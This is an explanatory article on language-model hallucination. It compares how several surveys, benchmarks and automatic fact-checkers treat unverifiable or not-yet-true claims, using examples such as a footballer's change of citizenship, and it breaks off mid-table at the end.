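# Distinguishing factual hallucinations from plausible unknown facts when evaluating language models

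## What a language model has and has not seen

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that predicts text. Its output is sometimes false or unsupported by any source a reader could check. Researchers call such output hallucination, though they disagree about what it must contradict or lack support from. To measure how common it is, they ask a model questions and compare its answers with a reference, often an encyclopedia or a database. An answer can fail this comparison because it is false, but also because the reference is incomplete or out of date, in which case the answer may well be true. Many tests count all of these failures as hallucinations. Whether they should depends partly on what text the model was trained on, when that text ends, and how the model treats sentences that were not in it.

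### Probabilities for words and sentences

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define a language model as a program that learns from data to give a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", to take their example, "blue" and "clear" should get high probabilities and "refrigerator" a very low one. The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication. For three words the rule is

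P(w₁w₂w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁w₂)

where the upright bar means "given that these words came before". To write text, the program typically draws a next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, adds it to the end and starts again.

The model gets these probabilities from training. Developers run a very large body of text, the training data, through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that the words that came next in the text get higher probabilities. This procedure does not label sentences as true or false. Later training, in which developers reward good answers, can make a model more accurate, but its output is still a string of likely next words.

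Training data, however large, leave out most of the sentences that someone could reasonably write. Jurafsky and Martin describe a collection that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". A model that only counted word sequences would give zero probability to that phrase and to any longer text containing it. Builders of counting models therefore move a little probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. Today's large models give some probability to every possible continuation. They also work on tokens, pieces of words that can be as short as a single letter, so even a surname that appears nowhere in the training data is made of familiar pieces. A sentence absent from the training data can still get a fairly high probability.

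Raw probabilities are awkward to compare. Each extra word multiplies in another number that is at most one, so long texts come out less probable than short ones whatever they contain. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, corrects for length. For a text W of n words,

perplexity(W) = P(w₁w₂…wₙ)^(−1/n)

which is the nth root of one divided by the text's probability. Lower perplexity means a more expected text.

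Jurafsky and Martin apply the formula to a toy language of three words (red, blue and green) and the text "red red red red blue". One model gives every word a probability of 1/3, so the text has probability (1/3)⁵ and a perplexity of exactly 3, equivalent to an even choice among three words at each step. Another model, trained on text full of red, gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. Under this model the text has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04096 and a perplexity of 1.89, while "green green green green blue" would have a perplexity of 10. Neither string is true or false, and their perplexities differ only because red was more common than green in the training text.

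### Where the training data stop

A developer has to stop collecting text some time before releasing a model. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing went into the training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for that model. A program that searches the web can supply newer text along with the question, but this does not change the training data.

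A model's published cutoff date can mean two things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff five months later, in July 2025. Such a gap is unsurprising because people keep writing about an event for years, so little text has accumulated about the last months before a cutoff.

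The cutoff date can also differ between sources within a single model. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular resource ends, and found that for many models this date differed drastically from the one the developer reported. One cause was that web archives contain many copies of pages older than the archive's own date. Another was that software for removing duplicate documents can leave several near-identical old versions of a page in place. The paper gives the example of a person who relies on a model's 2023 cutoff when asking for tax advice, although the tax code the model learned dates from 2022.

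Errors in the other direction, where a model knows about events after its stated cutoff, are worse for anyone who wants to test it on events it has not seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that this knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff, and that some developers state no cutoff at all. It recommends using the release date as a strict upper bound on what the model knows. Even this bound can fail, because the provider can at any time add later information to the standing instructions it places before each conversation.

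*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated training cutoffs by asking models about dated events and finding the point where their answers got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the estimate was September 2023, while OpenAI declared July 2024 and the model itself answered September 2021. The model declined 5.9% of questions about events before the estimated cutoff and 32.2% of those about later events, so it still attempted about two thirds of the later questions. Some of those answers may rest on the small amount of training data from 2024 and others may be guesses, and the cutoff date alone is not enough to tell which.

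A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's output on them. If the items get into the training data, a fault known as data contamination, the model's scores come out too high, and a test of what it does with unseen facts becomes a test of recall. *FutureBench* (2026) deals with the uncertainty about dates by first having each model answer with no supporting document, which shows which items it can already answer. It has 1,827 items on events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported cutoffs of the models tested on them, and 1,802 on events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. Collections like this go out of date quickly. For a model whose training data run to June 2026, every event in the later group precedes the cutoff.

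### Five statements about footballers

In *PROBELM*, a benchmark on which models rank statements by plausibility, Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024) give the example of an imaginary model whose training data end on 25 July 2011. The next day, the Brazilian footballer Marcelo, who played for Real Madrid, became a Spanish citizen. The facts about Marcelo are real, but the actual models that Yuan and colleagues tested have training data ending between 2017 and 2023.

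Marcelo's new citizenship was not in the data, but much of the evidence pointing to it was. He had played for a Spanish club since 2007. Spanish law let people born as citizens of Ibero-American countries, including Brazil, apply after two years of residence, and he had lived there for more than four. He also had a practical reason to apply, because Spanish football limited the number of players from outside the European Union and a Spanish passport would exempt him from that limit. Nothing comparable suggested that he would become a Chinese citizen. Yuan and colleagues point out that China does not allow dual citizenship, so a Brazilian would have had to give up Brazilian nationality to become Chinese.

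The table sets "Marcelo is Spanish" beside four other statements, one of them about a player invented for the purpose.

| Statement | In the data up to 25 July 2011 | True on 25 July? | True on 26 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcelo is Brazilian | Recorded | Yes | Yes |
| Marcelo was born in Spain | Contradicted: he was born in Rio de Janeiro | No | No |
| Marcelo is Spanish | Not recorded, but well supported by what is known | No | Yes |
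| Marcelo is Chinese | Not recorded, and poorly supported | No | No |
| Edivardo Lumes, the left-back, is Spanish | Nothing: the player does not exist | No fact to find | No fact to find |

A model can compute a perplexity for every row, including the one about the invented player. The three statements of nationality share their first two words, so any difference in perplexity among them comes from the last. If a model gave "Spanish" forty times the probability of "Chinese" after "Marcelo is", and each word were a single token, "Marcelo is Chinese" would have a perplexity about 3.4 times as high as "Marcelo is Spanish" (the cube root of forty). That order would agree with the evidence. "Marcelo is Brazilian" would presumably have a lower perplexity than both. But we could not tell from the three perplexities alone whether a statement was a recorded fact or an educated guess.

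### Three senses of "unknown"

Calling "Marcelo is Spanish" an unknown fact is correct for only one of the two days, because the word "unknown" covers several situations.

A statement may be true but missing from the training data. For example, "Marcelo is Spanish" became true on 26 July, too late for a model whose data ended the day before, though anyone with a newspaper could confirm it. Recent news is the obvious case, but old facts can be missing too, such as the name of a village mayor recorded only on paper in a local archive.

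A statement may also be not yet true. On 25 July Marcelo was not a Spanish citizen, even if there were good reasons to expect that he soon would be. A model that called him Spanish that day would have made a false statement, even though "Marcelo will become Spanish" would have been correct. A test that checks only names and nationalities, ignoring tense and date, cannot distinguish the false statement from the good forecast.

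Some statements are true or false, but nobody yet knows which. Yuan and colleagues give the example "the Earth is round", which they consider highly plausible given the knowledge available in ancient times, even though it was not widely accepted then. The statement was already true, but people still had to find that out. Many open questions in science are similar. Chemistry already determines whether a certain compound blocks a certain protein, but until someone runs the experiment, no document contains the answer, so more documents or a later cutoff would not help.

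Yuan and colleagues use the example of the round Earth to distinguish discovering knowledge from predicting events, and they say their benchmark tests discovery. Their footballer example fits that description badly. His change of citizenship was an event, and on 25 July there were good grounds for expecting it but no hidden truth about it to discover. A model that ranked "Spanish" above "Chinese" would have used those grounds well, even though the statement that he was Spanish was still false.

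Suppose a language model wrote "Marcelo is Spanish" a day before it became true. Nothing about the model changed when the statement became true, but the statement's score depends on the date of the reference source, the body of information against which a benchmark checks a claim. A copy of an encyclopedia from 25 July does not confirm the statement, while an updated copy from August does. Neither copy shows whether the model had reasons for the statement or guessed it by luck. The older copy also cannot be used to distinguish the statement from "Marcelo is Chinese", because it lists neither nationality. When should a test count such a statement as an error?

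## Hallucinations that conflict with the input, the context or the facts

Researchers define hallucination differently. Some compare a model's output with a document that the user supplied, some with known facts, and some with the model's training data. They also disagree about whether a statement must contradict what it is checked against to count as a hallucination, or only be unsupported by it.

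### Contradicting a source and adding to it

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the term to computer vision, where it was first used favourably for adding fine detail to sharpen a blurred picture. In research on text it came to mean a fault, which they define as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. Most of the programs they surveyed worked from such a source, summarising articles, translating sentences or turning tables into prose.

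An *intrinsic* hallucination, in their terms, contradicts the source. One of their examples is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, although the article gives 2019. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For instance, a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" is translated into English as "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend". The original neither mentions nor rules out the friend or the good mood.

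Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. In another example, an article reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and the summary adds that China has started trials. Someone who has only the article cannot confirm or refute this. Ji and colleagues accept that correct additions can make a text more informative, but they report that most researchers treat them with caution because they cannot be checked against the source. Tolerance is very low for summaries and higher for open-ended conversation, where the program should keep the user interested as well as stick to its source.

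If output is checked against the input alone, even correct information can count as hallucination. Models sometimes reproduce a real person's e-mail address or phone number from their training data, and Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination because these details were not in the input.

### Three kinds of conflict

People often ask a chatbot a question without supplying a document. If the question counted as the source, almost any informative answer would be an extrinsic hallucination, because it would add something that wasn't in the question. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey of hallucination in large language models, therefore widened the definition and distinguished three types.

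An *input-conflicting hallucination* deviates from the user's instructions or the material they provided. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of a short text about playing basketball with a friend called Hill. The model writes, "Lucas and I love playing basketball and this makes us good friends." The summary is acceptable apart from the wrong name.

A *context-conflicting hallucination* contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a model is asked about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league. It begins with Adam Silver, who held the post, but a few sentences later discusses the words and actions of his predecessor, Stern. A reader could notice the change of name without knowing anything about basketball.

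*Fact-conflicting hallucination* is output that contradicts established knowledge about the world. For example, a user asks for the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, and the model names Queen Urraca of Castile, but Zhang and colleagues give the correct answer as Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. Nothing in the question or in the rest of the answer reveals the mistake, so a checker needs an outside source.

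The survey does not always use "conflicting" to mean contradictory. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe giving a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asking which temple in Japan his mentor returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, a detail the paragraphs did not mention. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, without discussing whether the answer is true. Ji and colleagues would have classed it as extrinsic, since the paragraphs did not contradict it.

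### How unverifiable statements came to count

The definition of fact-conflicting hallucination was broadened between the survey's preprint and its journal version to include unverifiable content. In the abstract of the September 2023 preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote of content that "misaligns with established world knowledge". Leyang Cui (2024), the survey's corresponding author, defined the type in a January summary as content "not faithful to established world knowledge". In the journal version, a fact-conflicting hallucination is either inconsistent with established world knowledge or "cannot be verified by it".

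This either changed the meaning or only spelled it out, depending on how one reads "not faithful". Ji and colleagues use faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, so in their usage an unsupported addition is already unfaithful. In ordinary English the phrase is vaguer, and some researchers took the category to require contradiction. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) adopted the three types in their paper on *Drowzee*, a system for testing models automatically, and defined the fact-conflicting type as direct conflict with established world knowledge. Their example is a model's false statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature.

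A researcher could cite the journal version for either reading. Its new definition of hallucination includes unverifiable content, but the discussion just below still describes text that contradicts world knowledge. A later passage contrasting hallucination with vague answers uses "London is the capital of France" as the example and again describes hallucination as contradicting established facts.

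Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the wider rule is disputed. They write that many people would exempt unverifiable statements that agree with common sense, such as an idea for a research paper. They count all unverifiable content anyway, to have "a clear and actionable standard". They add that hallucinations are not always harmful, that a research idea may draw on widely accepted understanding, and that the question needs more discussion.

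This reason has some merit. A grader who exempts sensible statements must decide which ones are sensible, and two graders will often disagree. Under the rule, a grader with a fixed reference source, such as one dated copy of Wikipedia, only has to check whether the source supports each statement.

But the definition refers to established world knowledge, which is much larger than any one reference source. One good source is enough to show that a statement contradicts what is known, but showing that nothing known supports it would require searching everything. Zhang and colleagues say that there is no authoritative source for the facts and that choosing one to suit a given question and answer can be quite hard. The rule is clear only once someone has chosen a source, and graders who choose different sources can reach different verdicts. If the true name of a village mayor appears on the village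 website but not in Wikipedia, a model that gives the name has hallucinated according to a grader who uses Wikipedia, but not according to one who uses the website.

The rule is even less useful when every good answer is unverifiable. If a user asks for ten ideas for experiments, all ten are hallucinations under a literal reading, whether they are careful or absurd, so the score doesn't help developers improve the model. The model can avoid the label only by declining to answer, and the survey lists evasive answers as a separate fault, "under-informativeness".

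Graders could exempt research ideas without having to judge common sense if they checked only what a model asserts. Proposing to test whether a drug slows a disease is not asserting that it does, so the proposal would pass, while the statement "this drug slows the disease" would still need support. This rule would not help with "Marcelo is Spanish", written a day before it became true, because that is an assertion.

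The remark that hallucinations are not always harmful makes the position consistent, since the label then means only that a statement is wrong or lacks support. But it also makes a hallucination rate harder to interpret. A misnamed capital city and a reasonable hypothesis count equally, and the total does not show how many there were of each.

### Separate names for contradiction and fabrication

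Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish refuted statements from unverifiable ones but call both hallucinations. They first divide hallucinations into *faithfulness hallucination* and *factuality hallucination*. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the model's own reasoning, as when the steps of a calculation do not lead to the stated result. They include most of what Zhang and colleagues call input-conflicting and context-conflicting hallucinations.

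Factuality hallucinations include *factual contradictions*, which conflict with known facts, and *factual fabrications*, which either can't be verified against known facts or overstate how generally something holds. In one example of an unverifiable claim, a model writes that the building of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. No such animal existed, so no historical record covers its fate.

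The extra category lets a tester report two numbers instead of one. The name "factual fabrication" fits the tiger example but not an untested hypothesis. A chemist who suspects that a compound blocks a protein has not made anything up, even if no document confirms it yet. A statement can be unverifiable without being a fabrication, because *fabrication* describes where the statement came from and *unverifiable* describes whether a checker can find support for it.

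*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) similarly combined the two. According to that paper, recent work on language models applied "hallucination" only to non-factual statements and to fabricated, unverifiable knowledge, because true additions from a model's own knowledge can be helpful. Under this definition, the correct e-mail address is not a hallucination, at least as a matter of accuracy, but it is unclear whether the chemist's hypothesis is one.

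### Checking against the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, argues that the surveys by Zhang and by Huang both confuse hallucination with factuality, and that neither considers whether an answer agrees with what the model learned. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and factuality as whether the output is correct according to established outside sources.

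Bang and colleagues use the Summer Olympics to illustrate the difference between a hallucination and a failure of factuality. A model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 is asked when the latest Games took place, and it answers Tokyo, in July and August 2021. As of December 2024, the right answer was Paris. They call this a failure of factuality because the answer agrees with the training data. Answering Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would have been a hallucination.

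In another example, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. The model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues count this answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though it is true.

Bang and colleagues also describe a user who asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. The training data contain nothing about the shop, but the model starts to describe its unique collection of novels. Later training data could correct the answer about Tokyo, but no document could supply facts about Storyhouse, so the model needed to recognize that it had no information about such a shop. Bang and colleagues justify their distinction by this difference in remedies. Declining to answer when uncertain can prevent hallucination without adding any knowledge, while giving a model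 newer documents can improve factuality.

*HalluLens* shares three authors with the 2022 survey (Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung) and keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but changes their meanings. Intrinsic hallucination now covers output that the input does not support as well as output that contradicts it. Extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. In an example from the 2022 survey, a program given only a hotel's name and price range adds that the hotel is in San Diego, which the survey classifies as extrinsic. By the newer definitions, this could be intrinsic because the input does not support it. It also fits the description of extrinsic if the training data do not place the hotel there. Comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" between papers therefore requires checking which definition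 each one used.

Checking answers against the training data is difficult in practice because developers of leading models rarely publish those data. Bang and colleagues address this by taking questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have seen, and by asking about things that do not exist. The check is also open to an objection in principle, because they do not count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Text from the web supports many popular errors, so a model can repeat one of them without hallucinating. Bang and colleagues would reply that this is a factual error and that a factuality benchmark should catch it. That reply is consistent, but a user who wants to know whether to believe an answer then needs both a hallucination score and a factuality score.

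The word "inconsistent" is hard to apply to unknown facts. "Marcelo is Spanish" did not appear in data ending on 25 July 2011, but those data did not contradict it and contained good evidence that he could become Spanish. Bang and colleagues allow disputed statements if the training data contain supporting evidence, so their definition might seem to permit an inference from his years in Spain. Elsewhere they say that a model should ideally decline questions that go beyond its knowledge, including those that need up-to-date information, which suggests that it should not make this inference. Their definition does not specify how much of a statement the training data must contain to support it.

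### Four cases under six definitions

The table applies these definitions to four answers, none of which came with a document to check against. One is the outdated answer about Tokyo, checked in December 2024. In another, a model correctly guesses the name of a village mayor by giving a common local surname. Its training data do not contain the name, but the checker finds it on the village website. The third, "Marcelo is Spanish", dates from 25 July 2011, and the checker uses an encyclopedia from that day, which records that he is Brazilian and mentions no other citizenship. The last is the description of Storyhouse, which no source mentions.

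| Definition applied | Tokyo (outdated) | Mayor (lucky guess) | "Marcelo is Spanish" | Storyhouse (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, with world knowledge as the source | Hallucination (intrinsic) | None | Hallucination (extrinsic) | Hallucination (extrinsic) |
| Zhang and colleagues, early wording, read as requiring contradiction | Hallucination | None | None | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 wording | Hallucination | None | Hallucination | Hallucination |
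| Huang and colleagues | Hallucination (contradiction) | None | Hallucination (fabrication) | Hallucination (fabrication) |
| Bang and colleagues, hallucination | None | Hallucination | Hallucination, unless inference counts as support | Hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues, factuality | Factual error | Correct | Factual error until 26 July | Factual error |

Checking the answers against the training data instead of real-world facts reverses the verdicts on Tokyo and the mayor. Both verdicts on the mayor are reasonable, because the user received a correct name but the model had no grounds for it and would probably be wrong about the next village. A test that rewards the correct name encourages guessing, but one that penalises it lowers the model's score for an answer that a user would be glad to have.

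The claims about Marcelo and Storyhouse get the same verdict in each of the first four rows. If a hallucination must contradict known facts, neither claim is one, and if lack of support is enough, both are. A prediction with years of evidence behind it is therefore classed with a shop that a model made up. The check against training data could separate them, but only if a claim inferred from the data counts as supported. Factuality separates them a day later, because Marcelo has become Spanish by then and Storyhouse still doesn't exist.

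The table also depends on how complete the checker's source is. A complete register of Hong Kong businesses would contradict the claim that Storyhouse exists, because a real shop would be listed. An encyclopedia leaves out most bookshops, so a shop's absence from it means little. Li and colleagues build their tests with a logic program that answers "yes" to a query if it follows from the recorded facts and rules, and "no" otherwise. This method is safe for Murakami's prize because the list of Nobel laureates is complete. But if the database omitted a footballer's second citizenship, the program would wrongly answer "no" to a query about it.

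### Whether unseen facts are "technically" hallucinations

Yuan and colleagues classify all the scenarios in their plausibility benchmark, *PROBELM*, as "technically fact-conflicting hallucinations", because they are not yet facts of the world that the model has seen. The scenarios include statements that came true after the cutoff, like "Marcelo is Spanish", and less plausible alternatives, like "Marcelo is Chinese".

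The paper's description is right only if lack of support counts as conflict. Earlier, the same paper calls fact-conflicting hallucinations particularly problematic because they contradict known facts, which suggests a stricter meaning. By that standard, many of the scenarios are not fact-conflicting hallucinations. For example, the encyclopedia's statement that Marcelo was Brazilian did not rule out a second, Spanish citizenship. It is easier to argue that "Marcelo is Chinese" conflicts with what was known, but that argument depends on China's rule against dual citizenship and assumes he had kept his Brazilian nationality.

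The wider definition in the journal version of *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* appeared a year after *PROBELM* and only partly supports the description. It depends on whether established world knowledge can verify a statement, so the date of that knowledge matters. Yuan and colleagues selected their most plausible scenarios from facts that Wikidata, a public database, recorded after the models' training data ended. Anyone could look those facts up by the time the tests were run. The scenarios were unverifiable only as of the training cutoff, and the phrase about the world "the LLM has seen" shows that Yuan and colleagues had that date in mind. They checked against the training data, as Bang and colleagues later proposed, but used a term that refers to facts about the world.

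Another objection is that every definition above covers only text that a model generates. The statements in *PROBELM* come from Wikidata and from an automatic method of altering its entries, and the model only computes how unexpected each one is. On some definitions, the statements would be hallucinations, but only if a model asserted them.

Yuan and colleagues also credit the three conflict types to the wrong survey. They cite the 2023 journal version of the survey by Ji and colleagues, which has only the intrinsic and extrinsic types. The three conflict types are in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which expands the definition of Ji and colleagues. The terms in the survey they cite would have suited their purpose better, because an extrinsic hallucination doesn't have to contradict its source. With the training data as the source, "extrinsic" would have correctly described "Marcelo is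 Spanish".

Yuan and colleagues' argument depends little on the label, which applies equally to all the statements that a model has to rank and so cannot help rank them. They go on to say that some statements outside the known facts are more plausible than others. That claim assumes only that the model has not seen these statements.

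## Refuted claims and claims that no source settles

An encyclopedia from 25 July 2011 gives the footballer Marcelo's birthplace as Rio de Janeiro, which refutes the claim that he was born in Spain. It neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that he is Spanish, so that claim is unsupported but may still be true.

Even refuting the claim about birthplace takes some reasoning, because encyclopedias don't list the places where a person was not born. A checker has to combine the entry "Rio de Janeiro" with the knowledge that Rio is not in Spain and that a person has only one birthplace. People can hold more than one citizenship, so the entry "Brazilian" does not settle the claim about citizenship.

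### What a missing entry means

Researchers in databases and logic use the term *closed-world assumption* for treating anything a source does not record as false, and *open-world assumption* for treating it as undecided. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's timetable, because if it lists no Sunday flight to Oslo, there is none. The open-world assumption suits an address book, because people missing from it still have addresses.

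Whether a claim's absence from a source means the claim is false depends on whether the source is complete. A source can be complete on one subject, such as Nobel laureates, and incomplete on another, such as footballers' citizenships. A list of laureates printed in 2022 is complete only up to that year, so a checker who applied the closed-world assumption to it would wrongly reject the winner of 2023. The logic program in *Drowzee* makes the closed-world assumption throughout.

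### A scheme with three truth values

Hallucination tests often leave such choices unstated. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) want every test to state them. In their opening example, a user supplies a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call it true.

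In their scheme, the tester first chooses a *reference world*, W. This is the standard of truth, such as a document, a database or a position on a chessboard, together with rules about what can be the case in it. The *view*, V, is the part of that world that the model can see when it answers. The *conflict policy*, P, determines which source wins if two disagree. A *truth function* then gives each atomic claim c, made in response to an input x, one of three values:

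T(x, c) = true, false or unknown, given W and P

An answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false, but unknown claims alone do not make it one. The journal version of *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* instead classifies all unverifiable content as hallucination.

In one worked example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels exploring alienation and surrealism. The reference world is the official prize records, with a rule that they uniquely determine each year's winners. The view is empty because the model answers from memory, but the records still settle who won. The model is right about the themes of Murakami's novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize, and one false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination. Because the rule about unique winners applies the closed-world assumption to this one subject,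 nobody has to find a document stating that Murakami did not win.

In another example, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The model has a retrieved document that describes Freedonia as a fictional country in the 1933 film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. The conflict policy ranks the document above the user's premise and the model's memory. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about the capital and its location as false and the claim about the population as unknown.

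The last verdict is debatable. A fictional country has no real inhabitants, so one could mark the population as false on the same grounds as the location of Freedstadt, a city that the document never mentions. This answer is a hallucination either way, but an answer with only the sentence about two million people would have passed.

The same leniency applies to Storyhouse, the nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. If the reference world is an encyclopedia, the scheme labels a description of the shop's novels unknown, as it does "Marcelo is Spanish" on 25 July. It gives every claim that the reference world does not settle this same label and cannot rank one above another.

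### "True" and "likely true"

Liu and colleagues want anyone who extracts claims from an answer to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Suppose a model writes that a compound probably blocks a certain protein. If a program shortens this to "the compound blocks the protein" and then finds no evidence, it has tested a claim the model did not make. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a claim about a probability, which their scheme excludes unless it is precise enough to be falsifiable, as in "X is 70% likely to be true". Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the 70% was right, so a tester needs to check many such statements, about 70% of which should turn out to be true.

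Wording can decide the verdict under other definitions too. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines a hallucination as an unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. This definition would cover the bare assertion about the compound but not the version with "probably". That is fair to a careful writer, but a model could avoid the label by adding "probably" to every claim.

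Liu and colleagues leave hedged and unknown claims to separate rules, which they do not supply. Each tester must also decide how to split an answer into claims and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. No complete reference world exists for questions about the world at large, so they recommend a fixed version of a limited source, such as one snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the test then measures agreement with that source instead of truth. They leave testing models against a changing reference world to future work.

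### How an automatic checker works

A program can compute whether a claim about a chessboard is true, but checking ordinary prose is harder. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. The checker splits an answer into atomic claims, finds evidence for each in Wikipedia or on the web, and gives each a verdict. The answer's score is the share of its claims that are true.

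In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used this method on encyclopedia articles that three language models had written from memory. Another model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article they checked. Each claim had to name the subject, make a single statement and contain no opinion or hedging. Hedged statements are therefore not tested as if they were plain assertions, but the model that wrote the article also gets no credit for them.

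The program searched only for the subject's name, so that nothing in the article could influence what it found. It fetched the subject's Wikipedia page and, in a separate check, up to three pages from a list of 133 selected web domains. This search can miss evidence on pages about other subjects, such as an article on Marcelo's club that might mention his citizenship.

GPT-4.1-nano then compared each claim with the evidence and labeled it "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind. The reviewer found only 24 refuted claims among all 99, so at least nine of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. The review covered only one small model, but it suggests that "refuted" was that model's least reliable verdict. Older checkers also had trouble identifying false claims. Wang and colleagues report that a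 checker using GPT-4 and Google results reached an F1 score of 0.63 on this task. F1 combines the share of false claims that a checker catches with the share of claims it flags that are in fact false, and a perfect score is 1.

### Checkers with two, three or four verdicts

FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, already had a separate label for unsettled claims. Its labels were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". FActScore, which in 2023 introduced the method of splitting long answers into claims and checking each one, had only "supported" and "not supported". SAFE, a 2024 checker that uses Google Search, kept those two and added "irrelevant" for claims that do not bear on the question. It had no separate label for relevant claims that the search results neither supported nor refuted. VeriScore, also from 2024, brought back a separate label for such claims,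 and Saeed and Razniewski adopted its scheme to keep contradicted claims separate from claims without evidence.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, a benchmark with nine tasks, count every claim that the checker does not support as a hallucination. For an answer with n atomic claims,

hallucination score = (number of claims not supported) / n

HALoGEN uses one source of truth for each task and acknowledges that another source could give different results. The closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the source is false, suits some of these sources better than others. When a model writes Python code, the benchmark looks up each package in the Python Package Index, the standard public catalogue, and a name missing from it is probably invented. It looks up scientific references by title in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, where a real but obscure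 paper could be missing. It checks biographies with FActScore, which relies on Wikipedia, and Wikipedia omits a great deal about most people's lives, so a claim it doesn't support may still be true.

Most of the checkers described in 2026 papers have a separate verdict for unsettled claims, but they define it differently. A prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) tells the judge to answer "not enough evidence" if part of a claim cannot be verified, or if some search results support that part and others contradict it. *OpenFC* (2026) has a separate label for conflicting evidence and sets a cutoff date for the evidence, so a later document cannot change the verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also has four labels. Its judge may not fill gaps from memory, but the judge in *TriQua* (2026) may fill minor gaps with outside common sense.

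Verdicts on long sentences also depend on whether the checker splits them into separate claims. *DeepFact* (2026) checks whole sentences in research reports and labels a sentence inconclusive if any part of it is inconclusive. If sources confirm Marcelo's birthplace but don't settle his nationality, the sentence "Marcelo, who was born in Rio de Janeiro, is Spanish" would be inconclusive under this rule. A checker that splits the sentence would report one supported claim and one unsettled claim.

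Some checkers still use only two labels. *EAVer* (2026) labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported", and uses "unsupported" for claims that the evidence does not confirm.

| Checker | Year | Verdicts | Claim that the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 2018 | Supported, refuted, not enough info | Separate verdict |
| FActScore | 2023 | Supported, not supported | Counts as an error |
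| SAFE | 2024 | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Counts as an error |
| VeriScore | 2024 | Three, one of them for unsettled claims | Separate verdict |
| HALoGEN, by Ravichander and colleagues | 2025 | Supported, not supported | Counts as an error |
| *OpenFC* | 2026 | Supported, refuted, not enough information, conflicting | Separate verdict |
| *EAVer* | 2026 | Supported, unsupported | Counts as an error |

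Research on detecting hallucinations from a model's internal signals also tends to need a yes-or-no label for each answer. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, label an answer hallucinated if it commits to something that does not match the reference answer, and truthful if it matches or if the model admits that it does not know. Their formal task definition is more lenient and accepts any answer that does not contradict the truth. The two rules can disagree if a question has several correct answers and the reference lists only one.

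### Ten claims and two error rates

Suppose a model writes a short biography of a village mayor, and a checker splits it into ten claims and compares them with a source. The source supports six claims, refutes one and does not settle the other three.

| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
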